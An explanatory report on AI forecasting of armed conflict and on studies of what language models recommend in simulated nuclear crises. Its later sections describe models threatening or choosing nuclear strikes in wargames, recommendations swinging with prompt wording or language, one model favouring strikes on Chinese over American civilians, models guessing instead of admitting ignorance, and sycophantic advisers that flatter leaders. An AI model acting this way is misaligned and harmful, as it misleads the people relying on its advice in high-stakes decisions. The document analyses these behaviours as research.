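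A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Well-calibrated forecasts are not necessarily useful. According to VIEWS's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022), a report on a Scandinavian early-warning system for armed conflict, countries had no conflict deaths in 87.5 per cent of the months between 1990 and 2020. A program that gave every country a 12.5 per cent chance of deaths every month would have been perfectly calibrated over that period, with a Brier score of 0.109, but it would have given Syria and Switzerland the same risk. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions, or after adjusting for the questions' difficulty.

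### AI systems against the best human forecasters

A fair test of AI forecasting needs questions whose answers are not yet known. The training data of a 2026 model includes accounts of how Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine went, and instructing the model to ignore them does not work reliably. In its review *AI forecasting in 2026*, the forecasting website Metaculus is skeptical of claims of superhuman forecasting that rest on questions already settled. For the same reason, telling a current model to pretend it is February 2022 cannot show whether AI would have foreseen Kyiv's survival.

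The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems only on questions whose answers are not yet known. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Software generates the rest from databases of share prices, economic statistics and armed clashes. The benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Lower scores are better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117, and a model from xAI scored 0.102 a year later. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017 and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

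By July, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, and has several models forecast before another model weighs their reasoning. It was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

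Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, because its professional forecasters and the AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus then combined the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

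| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that season, down from nine in the spring. In September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

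Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It argues that ForecastBench compares today's AI with people who worked largely alone in July 2024, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and keep updating their answers. The company has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is fair. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The objection applies much less to Metaculus, whose human results are current.

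Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying prediction markets. When GPT-4.5 was given market prices on ForecastBench, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the prices they saw, so the result does not show that people forecast better than AI systems. The finding matters for war because a president secretly considering an invasion cannot look up a market price for its success.

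### Questions about war

Few of these questions concern war, and the ones about armed clashes suit a system that can look up past figures quickly. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested models on an actual war. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, as the United States and Israel attacked Iran and the fighting spread. At each moment, they gave several models only the news published up to then. They asked 42 questions that later events could settle, and five broader ones that they repeated every time.

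On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, the models identified the American build-up as more than a show. But mediators were reporting "significant progress" in talks in Geneva, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to the possibility that Washington would put sanctions and diplomacy first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated this much less likely, on the grounds that such a large deployment had created its own momentum. Overall, the models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors. They also tended to predict quick containment at first and a longer war only later, whereas a leader deciding whether to attack needs the forecast of a longer war at the start.

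This result covers one week of one war, and Li and colleagues did not intend it as a benchmark. Stronger models have come out since. Older models did much worse. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 whether deaths in 22 countries would rise by more than 30 per cent over the recent level. Given only the country and the dates, GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and so missed the escalation in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical formula that used recent violence, but not the country's identity, did better than either model. Giving the models recent event counts worsened their overall results. Current systems search for evidence and reason about it at length, so these results are a poor guide to how well they forecast.

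Most questions on ForecastBench and Metaculus are about whether something will happen, but a leader considering war wants to know what will happen if he attacks. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to expected AI to improve on them gradually, and thought it was still behind top superforecasters.

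A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a leader who is deciding whether to invade. If leaders order invasions mainly when their secret intelligence looks good, "if he invades, he will probably win" may be true of leaders in general but false for one who wants to invade for some other reason. He needs to know what the order itself would change. Researchers can hardly test such forecasts on real wars, because nobody can replay a war. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

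### VIEWS and Raven Sentry

The best-known public system for forecasting armed conflict is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Every month it estimates how many people will die in fighting in each country, up to three years ahead. Its models use data on past violence, economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. PRIO (2025) says VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024.

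High accuracy in forecasting wars is less impressive than it sounds, because most wars continue from one year to the next and last month's deaths very strongly predict this month's. In a forecasting competition VIEWS held in 2020, teams struggled to do better than predicting no change. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) concluded that models could predict changes over a few months to some extent, but that even sophisticated models still failed to anticipate sudden escalation. Location is also difficult to predict. For the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, but only seven squares had that many, according to *The geometry of conflict* (2026).

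An average forecast can hide the main danger. A forecast of ten deaths next month might include a small chance of a thousand, which is what a government most needs to know. VIEWS's researchers therefore started a second competition, in which teams forecast the whole range of possible outcomes. Thirteen institutions took part. According to PRIO, VIEWS's own benchmark, which the other teams were trying to beat, was in the lead by February 2025.

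Raven Sentry had a narrower task. American intelligence officers in Afghanistan built it in 2019 and 2020, when troop withdrawals were costing them informants and surveillance aircraft. Spahr (2024), in *Raven Sentry*, describes the system from the inside, as a former chief of staff of the intelligence section there. It warned of attacks on district and provincial government centres, roughly as follows:

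1. Analysts worked out what had come before earlier attacks. Some patterns went back to the war against the Soviet Union in the 1980s, and in some cases insurgents had attacked the same place at the same time of year with the same type of weapon.
2. Engineers trained the software on three databases of past attacks, then connected it to 17 commercial and public sources, including satellite images and news reports.
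3. The software looked for unusual activity, such as movement along old infiltration routes or markets closing early.
4. It adjusted the risk for conditions. Attacks were more likely on dry nights with little moonlight and a temperature above about 4°C.
5. If several signs together pushed the risk over a threshold, it issued a warning, which analysts checked against other intelligence.

By October 2020 the analysts judged Raven Sentry about 70 per cent accurate. In testing it warned of more than 41 attacks in five provinces, usually more than 48 hours ahead. Spahr does not say how the team calculated accuracy or how many false alarms the system gave, though its designers deliberately accepted some, as doctors do in cancer screening. The system ran full-time for less than a year before the Afghan government fell.

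### Why a leader's decision is harder to predict

When attacks are frequent, software has many examples to learn from and its forecasts can be checked quickly. Each alarm is also more likely to be correct. Suppose a system catches 90 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet weeks. The table compares a town that insurgents attack one week in five with a border where a war starts one week in a thousand.

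| Over 1,000 weeks | Town | Border |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks with an attack | 200 | 1 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 0.9 |
| False alarms | 40 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 82% | 2% |

The software is equally good in both places, but 98 per cent of its alarms at the border are false. To make half of them correct, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate, the share of peaceful cases that trigger an alarm, from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. They would have almost no past wars on that border to test the software on.

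A forecaster can improve its average score by mostly expecting things to stay as they are. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This advice is sound on nearly every day, but it makes forecasts worse on the day an invasion begins.

A large attack on a town also requires many people to gather and prepare, and some of this is visible. An invasion force is even more visible, as Russia's was in 2022, but the final decision to invade may be known to only one person. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* finds that experts who thought Russia would not invade Ukraine relied mainly on the enormous harm an invasion would do to Russia, and gave too little weight to its leaders' growing willingness to take risks. An AI forecast based on the assumption that Putin was cautious would probably have been wrong for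 the same reason.

The databases can also mislead. La Vie des idées reports that, before the full-scale war, a German research institute's annual survey rated the conflict between Russia and Ukraine "non-violent", at 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. Software trained on ratings like that would have underestimated the risk of war.

### Brenner's objections

In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) argues that AI will not end strategic surprise. He once headed US counterintelligence policy, and he draws his examples mostly from famous intelligence failures.

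His first point is that AI systems often lack the data they need. North Korea is hard to spy on, classification rules keep American agencies' information separate, and AI is making false information easier to produce. Better models still can't use documents that nobody has obtained, though they can get more out of public sources. For example, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes an AI agent that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question.

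Missing data does more harm if the model makes something up. In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis used AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, to measure how often models guessed instead of admitting that they did not know, as a share of the questions they failed to answer correctly. Among leading models, the rate ran from 4 per cent to 59 per cent. If a briefing called for 100 facts about an enemy's army that a model did not know, and the model guessed wrongly on half of them, it would give a general 50 false statements. The wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce such guessing.

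Brenner also warns against relying on precedent. In 1962 the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the risk. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded there were no offensive missiles on the island, since the Soviet Union had never done such a thing. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

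Better models could help here. Several models that Li and colleagues tested rejected the obvious precedent, a 12-day war in June 2025 in which Iran retaliated weakly, and correctly expected a broader campaign this time. In 1962, a good adviser could have pointed out that the lack of photographs meant little because no planes were flying to take them. It could have recommended a flight, but officials would still have had to agree.

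Officials who have already ruled out an attack are a harder problem. In 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought the idea too far-fetched. Software could have run that game overnight without asking them, but it could not have made them take the result seriously.

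Brenner's last objection is that adversaries, unlike the weather, can learn of a forecast and change their plans. Spahr likewise expects America's enemies to learn to trick AI systems and corrupt their data. More capable models will not remove this problem, because both sides will have them.

People and AI systems now put useful probabilities on political events every day, so Brenner goes too far when he writes that the future is "not amenable to probabilistic quantification". His argument is also mainly against letting AI decide alone, and human analysts made every historical mistake he describes.

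Reactions to a forecast make it harder to judge the adviser who gave it. Suppose a system gives an 80 per cent chance of invasion, the threatened country mobilises, and the attacker calls the invasion off. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent, although it may have prevented a war. A government that judged its adviser only by Brier score could replace one whose warnings had helped to prevent invasions.

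## What do AI models recommend in simulated crises?

AI models in simulated crises have often threatened or used nuclear weapons, but how often depends heavily on the game's rules and the prompt's wording. The evidence that models escalate more than people is thin. There is much stronger evidence that some models escalate more than others, and that the same model changes its answer when the wording changes. People who cite these experiments tend to merge these three claims.

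### Early wargames between models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play games lasting 14 simulated days, with one model playing all eight invented nations in each game. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Games started from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each version ten times.

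In one study, all five models tested escalated: GPT-4, an unfinished version called GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. They tended to get into arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most and was the only one that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. This suggests that ordinary chatbot training makes models less likely to escalate, though only one model lacked that training and all five are now long out of date.

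Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the version of the simulation that begins in peace to test how easily a user could make a model escalate less. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran ten games for each change. When they instructed it to reason privately about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell from 6.37 to 2.76, and nuclear attacks fell from about six across ten games to none. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, reduced the score to 3.33.

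Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result is good evidence that a user can make a model less aggressive, but a hawkish official could presumably make it more aggressive just as easily. They also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. An adviser that always recommended restraint would score very well on their measure but would endanger a country whose neighbour was about to attack.

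### Payne's nuclear crises

The best-known recent experiment comes from a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and how far it could trust its opponent.
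2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it was going to do.
4. It chose what to do, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.
5. The program revealed both moves at once and shifted territory towards the side that had acted more aggressively.

Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side took an action that Payne ranks at or above a tactical nuclear strike (a strike on a military target with a smaller weapon). This count slightly overstates nuclear use because it includes threats to destroy cities, which rank above an actual tactical strike. The exception seems to have been the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which ran for 40 turns. Neither side in that game went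 further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. In 268 cases where Payne could see what happened after a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four that it played against other models. It won six out of eight games when there was a deadline. The most extreme action it took in a typical game was moving tactical nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, and threatening the enemy's cities when there was one.

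The models also mispredicted one another's moves, which is the kind of mistake AI advice is supposed to prevent. Between 6 and 11 per cent of each model's forecasts seriously underestimated what the opponent was about to do. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would order an all-out conventional mobilisation, because GPT-5.2 had so often backed away from its threats. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes.

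### Did the rules reward escalation?

The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both armies, but there was no separate penalty for killing civilians. The models saw verbal descriptions of their options without the points attached to them, but they also saw the results of every earlier turn, so they could learn that restraint lost territory. Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but it is less puzzling given that a concession lost territory and earned nothing in return.

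Some of the prompts also encouraged nuclear escalation. In one scenario, the models read that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation" and that success required "decisive nuclear action". On the fourth turn of that scenario, Gemini roughly followed the prompt and made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war.

Payne also included random accidents to represent miscommunication and technical failure. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, so a threat could turn into a nuclear strike. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the accidents never made an action milder. It counts 46 accidents across the 21 games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it. Payne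 reports this, but at one point still describes GPT-5.2 as willing to escalate to all-out nuclear war.

Counting games instead of decisions also makes the results sound more extreme. An average game contained about 31 decisions. If a model had a 10 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each one, independently of the others, 96 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear strike. According to the LessWrong post, Payne's charts show that even the most aggressive model took actions at or above that level at most 11 per cent of the time. That rate would still be alarming in a real government, but it is far from recommending nuclear war in 95 per cent of crises.

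Payne anticipated the objection that the Cold War setting steered the models. He replies that each model played both sides and that the same setting produced very different behaviour. In the scenario about keeping allies, for example, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while GPT-5.2 stayed calm throughout when it played itself. This is a good reply to the idea that the rules determined everything, but it doesn't show how aggressive any of the models would be under rules that rewarded a settlement. Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario.

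In *Shall we play a game?*, a shorter account for general readers, Payne (2026) argues that the models' habits matter even though nobody is giving them nuclear codes, because people need to understand how models reason as these systems start to support human strategists.

### Do models escalate more than people?

In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave national-security experts and language models the same crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, summarise the result as showing that models "can be more aggressive" than the experts and that their answers shift when the scenario changes. Payne puts it more strongly, saying that the models were significantly more aggressive, and adds that they could not take proper account of differences between opponents. The comparison covers only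 one scenario and models from 2024.

Payne's study had no human players. He compares the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also notes that the taboo on nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is, because few crises have been severe enough to test it. People playing a game know that nobody will die, so they too may use nuclear weapons more readily than real leaders would. A fair test would have officers play Payne's game under the same rules.

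Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that we can learn about language models from such games, but very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They are not surprised that models escalate, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on published text would learn the exaggerated version.

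This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. League and Dawson (2026) ran another game between two nuclear-armed AI players, and their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, presents the cause as an open question.

In one exercise, a model seemed more cautious than the people it was imitating. In NSI's Arctic wargame, held in November 2025, an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT played Russia against 15 attachés and other officers. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and it lasted five turns, or about a day of simulated time. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships to block the way, banned exports of Arctic oil and complained to the UN Security Council. It never made a nuclear threat, which is one reason experts found its portrayal of Russia too rational.

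However, NSI's prompt included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model's caution, like the aggression in Payne's game, is therefore not evidence of a natural tendency. The exercise also took place only once, and no human team played Russia for comparison.

### How much do models differ from one another?

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, have run the largest test. They asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 scenarios written by experts. The scenarios covered crises, arms control, whether to build nuclear weapons, and what to do about another state's nuclear programme. The researchers varied the countries and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 responses.

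In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for Z.ai's GLM-4.7.

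A government's choice of model could therefore change the advice it gets, but the models don't rank simply from dovish to hawkish. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to recommend no escalation (58 per cent) and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use (1.9 per cent). Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

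The models' answers on arms control also depended on the options they were given. Models had to choose whether or not to cooperate, and GLM and Gemini chose not to about 70 per cent of the time. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a few of these prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14, they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as real negotiators usually do.

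A model's country of origin does not explain these differences well. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models in a game about sovereignty over Greenland and found that Chinese models escalated differently from Western ones. But in the nuclear benchmark, the two models that chose nuclear options most often, GLM and DeepSeek, and the one that chose them least often, ERNIE, are all Chinese.

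### How easily does the same model change its answer?

A model's recommendation can change when it is given the same crisis again. In the nuclear benchmark, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something else in others. Part of this variation was to be expected, because Jensen and colleagues set the temperature to 1 and shuffled the order of the options each time. Still, an official who disliked a model's first answer could keep asking for a different one. A model that recommends a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time has a 67 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five tries.

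Rewording the prompt has similar effects. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that models changed their decisions in a military crisis when the researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again. In the nuclear benchmark, adding sentences that put the state's survival at risk and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear share by 8 points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. These additions had no significant effect on the other five models. In the Greenland game, all eight models escalated more after the researchers primed them with coercion.

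*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found a much larger effect from changing the prompt's language. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed state in the last round of a ten-round contest against a state without nuclear weapons. Launching guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate. Touchent wrote prompts in four languages for three versions of the contest and ran each combination 30 times per model.

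The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched when its side was already certain to win.

| Prompt | Instruction on reasoning | Launches |
|---|---|---|
| English | None | 40% |
| English | Reason in English | 93% |
| English | Reason in Japanese | 37% |
| Japanese | Reason in English | 80% |
| Japanese | Reason in Japanese | 7% |
| Japanese | None | 0% |

Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons associates them more closely with their victims. The model often mentioned moral concerns when it reasoned in Japanese, although they were not in the prompt. But telling it to reason in English, when the prompt was already in English, raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent. An instruction that seems unrelated to policy can therefore greatly change the advice.

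Models' recommendations can also depend on which country they advise. In the nuclear benchmark, models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect states' different nuclear doctrines, which models often mentioned, rather than bias. An earlier CSIS benchmark seems to show the opposite pattern. According to Elbaum and Panter, it tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios in 2025, and the models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The two benchmarks used different models and covered different kinds of force, so their results do not contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about which countries models favour.

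*I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test of newer models. Each model leads a fictional country and can save 1,000 of its own civilians only by ordering a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American, a difference that doctrine cannot explain. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, although the same company makes all three. Results from one model may therefore be a poor guide even to closely related models, let alone its successors.

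### Playing a leader and advising one

Payne's models played either a president worried about looking weak or a party boss with a high tolerance for risk and a liking for dramatic gestures. A model that escalates in such a role may be acting the part well rather than recommending escalation. An adviser has the different task of telling the leader what is likely to happen and what might be done about it.

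Three of these experiments used GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state against a nuclear rival | Action ranked at or above a tactical strike in 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | The same, but defeat is final at the deadline | Action ranked at or above a tactical strike in every game |
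| Touchent | Advise a state that is sure to win if it launches | Launch in 93 to 100% of runs |

The figures for games and answers are not directly comparable, but the differences are too large for that to explain them. Whether the model was playing or advising doesn't fully explain them either, because GPT-5.2 was an adviser in both the calmest and the most violent experiment. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, described the contest as an academic game, and didn't mention civilians. Touchent chose this framing because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, and in that respect they were more cautious than the launch rates suggest.

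These results are a good reason not to let a model run a crisis. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) says that AI should not make nuclear decisions. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response unless its users can produce a safety case that others can audit. Matlin would use such games only to expose the failures of AI systems that might influence decisions. But a model that does badly when it plays a leader might still help a human leader by finding a flaw in a plan, and none of these experiments measured that.

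### The missing experiment

To test whether AI advice prevents miscalculation, researchers would have to let people make the decisions and give only some of them an AI adviser. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of whether models' tendencies change the decisions of people who work with the models. *AI nuclear integration* comes close to such a test. It put 113 people in a simulated crisis in which an AI system warned of a nuclear attack while the other evidence suggested there was none. This tests whether people trust a doubtful warning, but not whether having an adviser improves their decisions overall.

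A suitable experiment might go like this:

1. Researchers recruit military officers and officials, and give all of them the same intelligence file on a neighbour's military build-up.
2. They assign each person at random to work alone, with an AI adviser or with a human analyst. The group with human analysts would show whether any benefit comes from AI or simply from having a second opinion.
3. The researchers decide in advance what is really happening. In half the cases the neighbour is preparing to attack, and in the other half it is holding an exercise. They also fix how strong its army is.
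4. Before and after getting advice, each participant estimates the chance of an attack, the chance of winning a war and the likely losses. Those working alone make a second estimate after the same amount of time.
5. Each participant decides whether to strike, mobilise, negotiate or wait.
6. The researchers compare the estimates with the facts, and count both unnecessary attacks and failures to prepare for real ones.

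The last step matters because an adviser that always recommended waiting would stop its users from launching any unnecessary attack, but would also leave them defenceless if an enemy attacked.

The experiment would need far more people than NSI's exercise. Suppose 40 per cent of the officers working alone would order an unnecessary attack. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 30 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, would require about 360 officers in each group who faced a harmless exercise. About 80 would be enough if advice halved the rate to 20 per cent. Recruiting that many senior officers would be hard, and junior officers or students might respond to advice differently.

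A second version should have pairs of officers lead opposing states and bargain over a disputed province. In Fearon's model, correcting only one side's beliefs can make war more likely, so researchers should compare how many pairs go to war when neither side, one side or both sides have an AI adviser.

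## How could AI advice itself cause a miscalculation?

A leader can miscalculate by trusting AI advice too much or too little. Even without consulting AI, a government might start a war because it believes its AI will make victory easy. Experiments provide good evidence for some of these dangers, but the evidence for others is mostly analogies with the Cold War.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The task was to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones:

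1. Participants learned which features to look for and practised on five aircraft.
2. They then identified ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden.
3. After most answers, an adviser gave its own. The researchers described it as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and chose at random whether it was right.
4. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

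People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people who knew somewhat more and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a technology until they learn more and see its limits. The differences in rates are fairly small, and changing an answer was often sensible because the advice was often right.

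*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a later study, is more reassuring about soldiers. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. In rounds where a careful participant could work out the answer alone, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the AI was right; when it was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

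Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust a bigger problem than excessive trust. This figure is probably too high. They counted roughly as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so the count seems to include rounds in which people already had the right answer and no reason to change it.

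Distrust of automation can also be deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. In 2003, trust in automation and failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

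These results are weaker evidence about presidents than about young officers. A cadet can compare an aircraft's tail with a picture, but a president has no similar way to check a forecast of how long a foreign population will fight. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying quality. A more accurate AI adviser could therefore be more dangerous on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

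### Why most alarms would be false

Excessive trust is especially dangerous with warnings of a surprise attack, because surprise attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of quiet days. Over a million days, it would perform like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
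| Attack (100 days) | 99 | 1 |
| No attack (999,900 days) | 1,000 | 998,900 |

Only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or 9 per cent, are real. On average, an attack would come once in 27 years and a false alarm about once in three years. The system would still be right on 99.9 per cent of days, so its operators could easily come to trust it.

A second source of warning changes the result dramatically if it is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's.

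| Evidence | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One system gives an alarm | 9% |
| Both give an alarm | 99% |
| One gives an alarm and the other does not | 0.1% |

Requiring two alarms has a small drawback, because the two systems together would miss about 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1 per cent. The larger problem is that the systems may not be independent. If the second system repeated just a tenth of the first one's false alarms, a double alarm would be right only about half the time. Two AI models that read the same satellite feed, or learned from the same data, could easily share that many errors. In the false alarm of June 1980, the satellites and radars were a useful check because they did not depend on the computers producing the false missile counts.

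An alarm is more likely to be right in a crisis, because an attack is more likely. If the chance of an attack on a given day were 1 in 100, an alarm would be right 91 per cent of the time. But false alarms would probably become more common, because the other side would be moving real forces. If they occurred on 5 per cent of days without an attack, an alarm would be right only 17 per cent of the time.

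### Advice that pleases the leader

Sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with its user, makes its approval less informative. Suppose a president thinks a war plan is as likely to be good as bad. An honest adviser would endorse 95 per cent of good plans and 20 per cent of bad ones, so its endorsement would raise the chance that the plan is good to 83 per cent. If a sycophantic adviser endorsed the same share of good plans but 80 per cent of bad ones, its endorsement would raise the chance only to 54 per cent. A president who knew the adviser was sycophantic would learn little from its endorsement but would come to little harm. The danger is that a president who thinks the adviser is neutral will believe the chance is 83 per cent and be too confident in the plan.

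In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, expects the problem to be worse in authoritarian states. She argues that leaders who distrust their generals may replace some of them with AI agents they consider loyal. These agents would probably support whatever policy the leader wanted.

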